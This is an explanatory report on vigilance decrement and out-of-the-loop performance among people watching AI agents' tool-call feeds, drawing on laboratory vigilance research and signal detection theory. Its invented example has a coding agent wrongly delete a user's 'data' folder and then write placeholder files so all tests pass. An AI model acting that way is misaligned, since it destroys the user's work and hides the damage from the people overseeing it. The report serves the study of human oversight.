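# Vigilance decrement and out-of-the-loop performance when people watch AI agents work

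## What a person watching an agent is asked to do

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by acting on a computer as well as answering in text. A user gives it an instruction, and it works by itself until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. That stretch of work is an *agent run*. Each action in a run, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a web page, is a *tool call*. Many products list the tool calls on screen as they happen, with their results and the agent's stated reasoning. This list is the *tool-call feed*. The *watcher* is the person who follows the feed and is supposed to step in if something goes wrong.

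People watched automatic machinery for a living long before there were AI agents. Radar operators, airline pilots and power-plant control room staff all do some version of this work, and much of the evidence on how well people do it comes from jobs like theirs.

### The screen and the controls

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. A text panel shows the task, the planned steps, a description of each action, and a short summary of each group of actions. The other panel shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

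Other products differ mostly in how much they hide by default. Anthropic's *Claude Code cheatsheet* lists a key combination that expands the display of Claude Code, its coding agent, to a "verbose, full transcript view". OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has visible reasoning and a trace of all activity, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

Besides reading, the watcher can use a few controls. In Magentic-UI she can edit the plan before the run starts, approve or refuse actions the agent can't undo, and take over the browser herself. In Claude Code she can press Escape to interrupt the agent and type a correction, or press it twice to open a menu for going back to an earlier point in the session. ChatGPT agent lets her take over and later hand control back.

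These controls require very different things of her. Stopping a run takes one key and hardly any understanding. To correct the agent, she has to know what it got wrong. To take over, she has to be able to continue the task from wherever the agent left it, which may be a point she would never have reached herself.

### Supervisory control

Engineers named this kind of job *supervisory control* decades ago. The person instructs an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes in it, instead of doing the task by hand. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did much to shape the idea. The term draws an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, applies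 the term to work ranging from running nuclear plants to an elevator operator pressing the "door open" button on seeing a passenger coming. It divides the supervisor's work into five roles, which the right-hand column below applies to an agent run.

| Role | What the supervisor does | In an agent run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Decides what to hand to the automation and when to shut it down | Decides to delegate a software upgrade, and which folders are off limits |
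| Instruct (also "teach" or "program") | Puts the plan into the computer | Writes the prompt and sets the permissions |
| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Follows the feed, perhaps adding a remark |
| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand | Interrupts the run and repairs the damage |
| Learn | Takes from experience what will improve the next plan | Rewrites the standing instructions before the next run |

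The roles run at different speeds: monitoring alternates quickly with small adjustments, intervening leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan only over the long run. In a separate short essay, *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions instead of five, adding diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. The longer list is more useful for agents because a watcher can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

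The agent case fits this scheme well in how the computer acts but badly in what the supervisor sees. The computer acts on new information by itself, with only general authorization from above, which is supervisory control in the strict sense used in Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 report. The report also accepts that a supervisor can't be aware of everything going on in the system. It concludes that an ideal system would supply only the information a particular decision needs, put it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to trouble, and suggest what to do about it. A plain tool-call feed does little of this, because it lists everything chronologically and makes a harmless file listing look about as important as a deletion.

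Supervisory jobs have always been demanding. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) describes jobs in which operators' decisions can lead to very large losses, and in which good performance means absorbing a lot of information quickly and drawing fairly complex inferences from it.

### Noticing, and then acting well

The rest of this report is about whether the watcher notices that something has gone wrong and, if she does, whether she can then act well.

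Noticing a problem and correcting it are separate tasks, because a tool that helps with one may not help with the other. An alarm can get a person's attention without showing her how to repair a half-finished change to forty files, and a working stop button doesn't help if she has seen no reason to press it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues illustrate the second point with an agent that buys museum tickets for the wrong day. The user has to recognise that the day is wrong before she can correct the agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly argues, from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that a pause button helps only a user who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

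In a *takeover*, a person goes from watching an agent to acting, and has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and correct it. Before a takeover, the person supervises the agent without controlling it directly, which the human-factors researcher Immanuel Barshi calls being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". He says someone on the loop has to be ready to step in when the automation fails.

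### An invented run

The following example is made up, with numbers included to make the definitions concrete. Real runs may be much shorter or longer.

A developer asks a coding agent to move a project to a new version of a software library. The run lasts 40 minutes and contains 480 tool calls, one every 5 seconds. The developer has switched on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets the agent act without asking, and she watches the feed. At minute 31, on call 372, the agent deletes the folder "data" by mistake instead of clearing out "data_tmp", a folder of temporary files. The wrong name appears in its stated reasoning about 5 seconds before the command runs. The command succeeds, so no error message appears. Last night's backup holds most of the folder, but not what the developer added today. The agent makes 108 more calls in the remaining 9 minutes. In some of them it finds that files are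 missing and writes placeholders for them, and all the tests pass at the end.

This is a *silent failure*, an error that triggers no alarm or failed check, so only a person looking closely can find it. It is one entry in 480, about 0.2 percent of the feed. The person may not have time to read every entry properly. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they can read 20 words in 5 seconds, and a command with its reasoning and output can easily be longer than that.

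According to Anthropic's documentation, no allow rule in Claude Code can approve the removal of certain "critical paths" in advance, so an attempt to delete one triggers a safety stop. The example assumes that "data" is an ordinary project folder and not one of these paths.

### Five terms

*Vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer a person keeps watch. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by having people watch a clock-like dial. In the invented run, a developer who would have caught the wrong folder name in minute 3 misses it in minute 31.

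*Automation complacency* is checking an automatic system less often than its failures warrant, typically after a period of reliable operation. For example, after 371 harmless calls the developer no longer reads the folder names and only glances down for red text. Reading less of what a very reliable agent does can be sensible, so calling it complacency requires some idea of how often the agent fails and how serious those failures are. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

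A person who misses an agent's error 31 minutes into a session may do so because of the vigilance decrement, which comes from time spent watching, or complacency, which comes from the agent's good record. A long run without errors can lead to both, and we can't tell from the miss alone which one caused it. The cause affects the remedy, since a rest break may help a tired watcher but do nothing for one who has concluded that the agent doesn't make mistakes.

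*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on. Researchers divide it into perceiving (level 1), understanding (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). The developer reaches level 1 if she sees the deletion in the feed, level 2 if she realises that "data" is the folder she needs, and level 3 if she foresees that the agent will soon fill the gap with placeholders. Each level depends on the one before, and a person can get stuck at any of them. A developer who stops at level 1 could truthfully say afterwards that she saw the deletion, but seeing it would not have helped her.

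The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is that when automation fails, a person who was monitoring it recovers more slowly or less well than one who was doing the task. A developer who had spent the half hour moving the files by hand would know what was in "data" and which later steps relied on it, but the watcher has to work that out before she can safely restore anything. To establish the problem, a study has to compare watchers with people doing the work, who might recover just as badly.

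*Time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. For the deletion, it is the 5 seconds between the wrong name appearing in the agent's reasoning and the command running. All four parts of the takeover have to fit within that time, so a watcher who needs 3 seconds to notice and 4 to understand is too late even if her finger is already on the Escape key. Later consequences have their own time budgets. The developer has minutes to stop the agent before it builds further work on placeholder files, so a slow but well-informed takeover can still be very useful there.

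### Watching, approving, and coming back later

"Human oversight" of an agent can mean at least three different arrangements, and evidence about one often gets quoted in support of another.

With a *live feed*, the agent doesn't wait for the watcher's approval. Nothing prompts her to pay attention, and the run continues unless she intervenes. The vigilance decrement applies most directly to this arrangement.

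An *approval prompt* is a request that halts the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. The user doesn't have to notice when to step in, because the software picks the moment. In the invented run, a prompt before the deletion would have given the developer as long as she liked to decide, instead of 5 seconds. But it would not have made her read the folder name, and if the agent had asked about every call, she would have faced 480 prompts in 40 minutes. Prompts therefore replace the problem of missing a rare event with that of answering a frequent question carelessly. A request for input also doesn't always halt the agent. According to the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT agent can in some cases continue when the user doesn't give the feedback it asked for.

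Some products are moving away from prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* page says that Claude Code asks users on several plans once whether to switch to "auto mode" if their saved setting is different. *Advanced features*, an unofficial tutorial, says that a background classifier in this mode decides which tool calls are safe to run without a prompt, and that recent versions start in it. A user in auto mode who wants to oversee the routine calls has to go back to watching the feed, though many people seem to prefer to walk away while the agent works.

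*Leaving and returning* means starting the run, doing something else and inspecting the result. Eight of the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to work this way, largely because the agent was slow. The laboratory team that Passi and Singh observed uses this as its method, running agents under fixed conditions and examining the outputs, logs and failures afterwards. Vigilance decrement doesn't occur because nobody is watching the run, but by the time the person looks, it is too late to stop any irreversible action. The developer who returns at minute 40 finds passing tests and a "data" folder with files in it. She is out of the loop and has to use a long record to reconstruct how the agent produced them.

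People combine these arrangements within a single run and also do oversight work that fits none of them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight work: setting limits before the prompt, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. The first two happen before the agent carries out any of the plan. A developer who had put "data" off limits at the start would not have needed to be vigilant at minute 31.

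### Monitoring as an official safeguard

Both law and company policy rely on a person to watch the agent. Under the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them monitor operation, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Many everyday agents, probably including ordinary coding assistants, fall outside both groups.

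OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* told users that "you're always in control", since they could interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. OpenAI also lists a "watch mode" as a safeguard, which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, the mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive. Software can detect inactivity more easily than it can detect whether an active user is reading the feed.

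## Laboratory experiments on how fast detection declines

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers had long training and good reason to care about the job, yet the longer they watched, the more often they missed the blips that indicated a submarine. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his 1948 experiments were the first systematic attempt to study the problem in the laboratory. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on keeping tank crews alert, tells this history and summarises much of the later research.

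### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth needed a task that was as dull as watching a radar screen but let him know exactly when each signal occurred. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, jumping the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip.

Accounts differ on how often the double jumps occurred. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, while Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes. PsyToolkit, which offers a computer version of the test, gives a rate of just over half a percent of all jumps. That fits the half-hour figure better, since 12 in 1,800 jumps is 0.67 percent and 12 in 1,200 is 1 percent. In either case, about 99 jumps in 100 needed no response. Bad calls are rarer still in the invented agent run, at one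 in 480.

Some participants watched for an hour and others for two. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the same drop drastic. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a modest fall in detections can be a large rise in misses. If a watcher catches 75 signals in 100 instead of 85, her misses increase by two thirds, from 15 to 25.

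Mackworth also tried several ways of changing the result. One group's performance recovered completely after a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions. Another group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply when the only message came, an hour in, and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters told them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference.

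*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, reports that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This seems slightly inconsistent with the telephone result, since that message also urged people on. The review treats the call as a salient interruption, which suggests that the ringing may have mattered more than the message.

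### How early the loss comes

Comparing one half-hour with the next can't show how detection changes within the first half-hour. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to find out by combining 37 studies of simple visual signals published between 1950 and 1971. When he plotted all the results on one graph, they showed no clear pattern. He concluded that the main problem was that hardly any of the studies had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

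He therefore took each study's best score within the first 30 minutes as its starting level, grouped the studies by that level, and drew a curve through each group by eye. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. Half of that loss came in the first 15 minutes and almost all of it by about 35 minutes. Teichner's 1974 article under the same title is the usual citation for this time course. *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises it in nearly the same way, with the decline complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it in the first 15.

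These numbers are often cited, but they are rough. Measuring the loss from the best score exaggerates it, because a best score is partly luck and later scores would tend to be lower even if nobody's attention had faded. But many of the studies averaged their results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides a steep drop at the start. Teichner also complained that participants had too little practice. The 10-point loss is an average across studies whose results varied a great deal, with about as many smaller losses as larger ones.

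Detection declined most in tasks that kept the eyes working. In one of them, a clock hand swept round continuously and the signal was a brief pause. Teichner left these data out of his main curves because the declines were usually far larger than in any other task, and he attributed the excess to eye fatigue. People got much worse at detecting very short pauses, but when the pause lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, the declines were mostly within the range he found for other tasks.

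A decline can also start much sooner than 15 minutes, sometimes within 5, according to McCarley and Yamani's *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*. Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) showed people a series of blurred digits and asked them to respond to the zeros. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites their experiment as an example of a decline in the first few minutes. The 2025 review reproduces another example from Melrose and colleagues (2019), who compared humans with jumping spiders. Over three periods of about four minutes each, the share of signals detected fell from about 80 percent to about 70 percent in humans and from 57 percent to 40 percent in spiders.

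People who still detect the signals also take longer to respond as a watch goes on. McCormack found in 1958 that response times increased during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. Jenkins found in the same year that detections fell and responses to a separate light became slower, and that a 30-second interruption every 5 minutes greatly reduced both effects. Slower responses matter most when there is little time to respond, as with the 5 seconds before the deletion in the invented run.

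Some tasks show little or no decline. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't fall with time when the signal stays in view. An entry in a tool-call feed stays in view until newer ones push it off the screen. Complicated displays have produced contradictory results. Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal. Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found almost no decline, although their participants missed signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the problem perplexing and leaves it unresolved.

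### Blindness and reluctance

So far the measure has been the share of signals detected. This share can fall because the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because she tells them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before she reports one.

Donald Broadbent introduced signal detection theory, the mathematics for separating these, to vigilance research at a symposium in 1961. The theory assumes that every event, harmless or not, produces some evidence in the observer's mind. Signals produce more evidence on average, but the distributions for signals and harmless events overlap, so one can look like the other. The observer sets a threshold and reports any event whose evidence exceeds it.

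Two rates are enough to locate both the overlap and the threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that she reports by mistake. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2. Then:

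d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two distributions. It is zero for someone who is only guessing. The *response criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the distributions, and it increases as the observer demands more evidence.

In an invented example, someone tests our developer by planting many bad calls in a very long feed, because a single bad call isn't enough to measure a hit rate. Early in the watch, she catches 85 percent of the bad calls and wrongly objects to 5 percent of the harmless ones. Later, she catches 70 percent and wrongly objects to 2 percent.

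| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate, H | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| z(H) | 1.036 | 0.524 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.68 | 2.58 |
| Criterion, c | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Her miss rate has doubled from 15 percent to 30 percent, but d′ has hardly changed, so she can still tell a bad call from a good one about as well as she could at the start. Nearly all of the change is in c, which means she has become more reluctant to object. In a run with 479 harmless calls, she would have raised about 24 false alarms at her early rate and about 10 at her late one.

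If she instead lost sensitivity, with d′ falling by 20 percent and c staying at 0.30, her hit rate would drop to about 0.78 and her false-alarm rate would rise to about 0.08. Researchers therefore need the false-alarm rate to tell which change has happened, and a study that counts only detections doesn't record it.

Early studies disagreed about whether sensitivity (d′) falls during a watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found no fall, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that paused, found a clear one. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets, who had helped develop signal detection theory, could compare the results of many more experiments. According to the 2025 review, he found that observers consistently became stricter about reporting a signal as time passed, and that this often explained the whole drop in detections. Significant losses of sensitivity were less common, and were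 around 20 percent when they occurred.

### When sensitivity falls

Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity declines only when a high *event rate* is combined with a load on memory. The event rate is how often something appears that the observer has to check, whether or not it is a signal. In a "successive" task, the observer has to compare each event with a standard from memory. In a "simultaneous" task, everything she needs for the judgement is in front of her.

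*The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment that used sounds to compare two detection tasks at two speeds. In the successive task, each event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so the listener had to remember the normal loudness. In the simultaneous task, each event was a burst of noise and the signal was a burst with a tone inside it. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. The faster rate had twice as many signals, so any one sound was equally likely to be a signal at both speeds. Participants listened for three blocks of 15 minutes.

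Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, which indicates a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the successive task was combined with the fast rate. In a second experiment with lights, d′ similarly fell in the successive task but not in two simultaneous tasks. Swets classed an event rate as high when events came 2.5 seconds apart or less. The invented agent run is slower, at one call every 5 seconds, but reading a call takes far more work than listening to a tone.

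Event rate affects performance even apart from its effect on d′. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals less accurately and more slowly as events come faster, and that several investigators consider event rate probably the most powerful stimulus factor. When events come at fixed intervals, observers can rest briefly between them. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, people had to watch continuously and performed worse.

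See and colleagues (1995) then found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than Parasuraman's rule allowed. Their meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of variability in the data. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and a large majority of conditions showed some loss.

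They also found that the effect of faster events depended on whether the task was sensory, such as judging brightness or loudness, or used symbols such as letters and digits. As events came faster, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose steeply in successive tasks with sensory signals, to about 1.0, and in simultaneous tasks with symbols, to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, including successive tasks with symbols, faster events went with a slightly smaller predicted loss. Reading commands while remembering what the agent is supposed to be doing seems closest to a successive task with symbols. If so, a faster feed might not reduce the watcher's sensitivity, but going from single digits to whole commands is a large extrapolation.

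### Is the loss of sensitivity an artefact?

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses may not be real. Modern vigilance tasks are often short and easy, so people make very few false alarms. When observers become stricter about reporting a signal, their hits and false alarms should both fall. But if they were already making almost no false alarms, only their hits can fall much, so their calculated sensitivity drops even if only their criterion has changed.

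Suppose an observer raises no false alarms in either half of a session while her hit rate falls from 95 to 85 percent. Since z(0) is infinite, the researcher has to enter some small number for the false-alarm rate, F. If he enters 0.5 percent for both halves, d′ falls from 4.22 to 3.61, which looks like a substantial loss of sensitivity. But if her true false-alarm rate had fallen from 0.5 to 0.07 percent, her sensitivity would not have changed. A session with a few hundred non-signals is too short to distinguish those two rates.

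The three researchers tested the idea by giving people more opportunities for false alarms. Participants read words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named ordinary objects. For the second group, they also included lures, which named creatures without four legs and were as common as targets. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity. When they compared only targets with lures, the loss disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

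In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Hancock and Szalma (2019) partly repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 people and got the same results with nonparametric and corrected measures. In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, Fraulini (2017) objected to the original paper on theoretical and methodological grounds. According to the 2025 review, Fraulini was right that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the older literature, though their title limits the claim to "modern" tasks. An explanation that depends on false alarms being rare explains older experiments less well when people made many of them, as in the pausing-clock study by J. Mackworth and Taylor.

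Still, the worry about false alarms is sound. *Beyond detection rate* raises the same concern about commonly used tasks, and in 1972 Teichner refused to use signal detection measures partly for this reason. The choice of statistic can also create the problem. McCarley and colleagues showed by simulation in 2021 that A′, a popular substitute for d′, drops whenever an observer becomes more biased in either direction, even if true sensitivity stays constant.

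People also sometimes stop looking, which complicates the measurements. Suppose our developer keeps her early standards but spends a fifth of the time looking at her phone. She would then catch 68 percent of the bad calls and object to 4 percent of the harmless ones. Her d′ would fall from 2.68 to 2.22, and her c would rise from 0.30 to 0.64. She would appear less sensitive and more reluctant to object, even though neither her sensitivity nor her reluctance had changed while she was reading.

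Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying how strong the signal is. The share of "signal" responses, plotted against signal strength, forms an S-shaped curve. Lower sensitivity makes the slope shallower. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve towards stronger signals. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't looking misses even obvious signals.

McCarley and Yamani used this method with 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block of the task than in the first. Later work has mostly cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity but has supported the other two changes.

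- Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and compared the first four minutes with the last four. The evidence was decisive for lapses and strong for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" for lower sensitivity, which in this kind of statistics means barely better than none.
- A reanalysis of data from 553 people who had done a different task, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, pointed to the criterion and lapses. The same data had earlier seemed to show a highly significant loss of sensitivity, measured by A′.
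- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, published their plan in advance and again found that the criterion and lapses explained most of the decline.
- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint with 356 participants, reports decisive evidence *against* a loss of sensitivity and blames an earlier finding of one on a badly specified statistical model.

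The shift to a stricter criterion is about as well established as any finding in this field, and lapses of attention are also well supported. Sensitivity probably falls in some tasks and not others. Several of the recent studies asked people to judge the distance between two small marks, often in fairly short sessions, so they can't settle whether sensitivity falls in long, fast tasks that load memory. Even if sensitivity holds, a person watching an agent can miss errors through reluctance to respond or lapses of attention. A developer who is able to recognise a wrong folder name can still let it pass because she isn't sure enough to interrupt or isn't reading at that moment.

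### Rare signals and sensible reluctance

People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even if they have only just started the task. This is called the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, a task modelled on checking luggage by X-ray. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

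A 1969 vigilance experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun found the same tendency. People saw a row of six disks every 2 seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. One disk was larger on 2 to 36 percent of trials, depending on the group. Where these signals were more common, people reported more of them and also raised more false alarms, which indicates a looser criterion. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards than people who trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the later test.

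The effects of low prevalence and time on watch can add up. A person watching an agent that rarely fails may begin with a strict criterion and become stricter over time. This shift may be reasonable, since people in an experiment may start out expecting more signals than there are and gradually learn the true rate.

Signal detection theory gives a standard for how strict she ought to be. Let p be the probability that an event is a signal. An observer who wants the best result on average should respond when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, where:

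β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The first bracket is the ratio of harmless calls to bad ones, and the second is the importance of avoiding a needless interruption relative to catching a bad call. If one call in 480 is bad, the first bracket is 479. If the stakes are equal, β is also 479, so the developer should interrupt only when what she sees is at least 479 times as likely to come from a bad call as from a harmless one. If catching the bad call matters 100 times as much as avoiding a needless interruption, β falls to about 4.8.

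We can work out what these thresholds would mean over a run of 480 calls by using the developer's early sensitivity of 2.68 and assuming that both distributions are bell curves of the same width.

| How much more catching a bad call matters | β | Chance of catching the bad call | Needless interruptions per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 479 | 17% | Fewer than 0.1 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 78% | 13 |
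| 1,000 times | 0.48 | 95% | 69 |

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, a perfectly rational watcher would miss the bad call about five times in six. Bad calls are so rare that nearly all the calls that look bad are fine, so the watcher does better by letting most suspicious calls through.

The developer's thresholds convert to the same scale, because β equals e raised to the power d′ × c. Her β rises from about 2.3 early in her watch to about 7.2 later. If a bad call matters 100 times as much, the best threshold lies between these values, so she starts out interrupting somewhat too readily and ends up somewhat too reluctant. If it matters 1,000 times as much, she is too reluctant from the beginning and becomes more so.

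The developer would need to know p to use the formula, and she almost certainly doesn't. Teichner doubted that even laboratory participants learned the true frequency of signals from their short practice, and they at least had an experimenter who knew it. The developer has only the agent's record so far. A record of 371 harmless calls fits a failure rate of one in 480, and fits a rate of one in 5,000 even better. The formula gives thresholds about ten times apart for these two rates.

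## Competing explanations of why attention fails on watch

Psychologists agree more about how detection declines than about why. Some think the watcher has too much to do, and others think she has too little. The cause matters when designing a tool-call feed, because an exhausted watcher needs less to read and a bored one may need more.

### Too much work

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that every judgement draws on a limited supply of mental resources. A continuous watch leaves no time to replenish it, so detection falls.

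Part of their evidence comes from questionnaires, in which people who have just finished a vigilance task tend to rate it as demanding and report more distress and less engagement than before they began. Stronger evidence comes from ultrasound measurements, which show that blood flow in the brain slows over a watch as detections fall but stays steady in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect. This suggests that the work of detecting causes the slowing.

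Nobody has measured a mental resource directly, so resource theory can become circular, with the fall in performance serving as the only evidence that resources ran out. Some results also fit badly with the idea that resources have run out. Mackworth's telephone message, for example, sharply improved performance an hour into the watch. Bergum and Lehr reported in 1963 that people recover towards the end of a watch, which happens when they can tell that the end is near. A defender can answer that people keep some resources in reserve, but then motivation decides how much they use, and some of the rival theories are about motivation. A decline can also occur without a heavy workload. Gunn, Warm and colleagues (2005) found one in a 32-minute drone simulation that participants rated as fairly undemanding.

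### Too little work

Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) proposed almost the opposite, that a monotonous task lets people slip into responding automatically, without thinking about what they see. In their test, single digits appear in quick succession for about four minutes, and participants press a key for every digit except 3. People tended to speed up just before they wrongly pressed for a 3, as if they had stopped checking the digits. Those who made more of these errors also had more everyday lapses of attention.

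Critics reply that the test may measure haste. Someone who presses quickly can see the 3, know what it means, and still fail to stop her finger in time. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) also found that people rated such tasks as demanding and stressful, which would be surprising if they were doing them mindlessly.

The test is more like answering a stream of approval prompts than watching a live feed, because someone answering prompts also clicks "allow" repeatedly and must occasionally hold back. Even if the critics are right that the errors come from haste, haste would be a problem for approval prompts too.

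### Losing control of attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek offered a compromise in 2015 called the *resource-control* account. They suggest that the supply of resources stays constant during a watch, but control over where they go weakens. The mind wanders by default, and keeping it on a dull task takes effort, so as control weakens, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. This would explain how watching can be both boring and tiring.

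The evidence for the mind-wandering account comes largely from experiments that interrupt people and ask what they were just thinking about. Off-task thoughts become more common as a task goes on, and so do errors. But the account doesn't fully explain why control over attention weakens. If control weakens because it gets tired, the account is itself a kind of depletion theory. The evidence is also mostly correlational, and people's minds may wander because they have started doing badly.

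### Something better to do

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) start from the fact that a person can use her attention for only a few things at once, so watching means giving up other things she could do with it. They argue that the feeling of effort is how people experience the value of what they are giving up. On this account, a developer finds the feed increasingly hard to follow because some part of her mind has judged that her phone or her full inbox would be a better use of her time, not because she has run out of some mental resource.

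The best evidence is that rewards can restore performance in people who had seemed too tired to do well. Rewards don't always stop the decline, though. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman and colleagues (2016) gave people a ten-minute attention task and $18 that they could lose. Performance declined as usual when every error cost a little money, but it declined less when an error on one target near the end would cost the whole $18. The same group had earlier found that steady rewards raised overall performance without slowing its decline.

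The theory doesn't by itself explain why attention fades over time, because the phone is about as tempting in minute 3 as in minute 31. Perhaps the watcher learns how rarely anything goes wrong and comes to value watching less. Researchers can also seldom measure how much a person values the alternatives, so they can explain almost any result afterwards by supposing that the alternatives were attractive.

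### Is the decrement a product of bad tasks?

These theories all treat the decrement as a fact about human attention, but *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) treats it as a reasonable adaptation to conditions that someone else imposes. In a typical experiment, an outsider decides what counts as a signal and requires the participant to keep looking for it on a tedious display. Hancock calls the resulting decline "iatrogenic", the medical term for an illness that treatment causes, and holds display designers responsible.

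Some evidence supports him. In a follow-up to the drone simulation, Parsons, Warm and colleagues (2007) let participants use the mouse to destroy threats they had detected, and the decrement disappeared. Because this small change removed it, the decrement may not reflect a limit of the brain.

The usual reply is that automation creates these same bad conditions at work. Warm and his colleagues argued that automation turns people from controllers into monitors, however good the display is. A laboratory can therefore be artificial and still be a fair model of some jobs. This doesn't refute Hancock, who wanted designers to eliminate enforced monitoring altogether.

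How well the laboratory vigilance task models watching an agent depends on who is watching. An employee whose job is to monitor someone else's agent all afternoon is much closer to Mackworth's participants than a developer following her own agent is, because the developer chose the task, decides what counts as an error, and can stop whenever she likes.

### Is there a biological limit?

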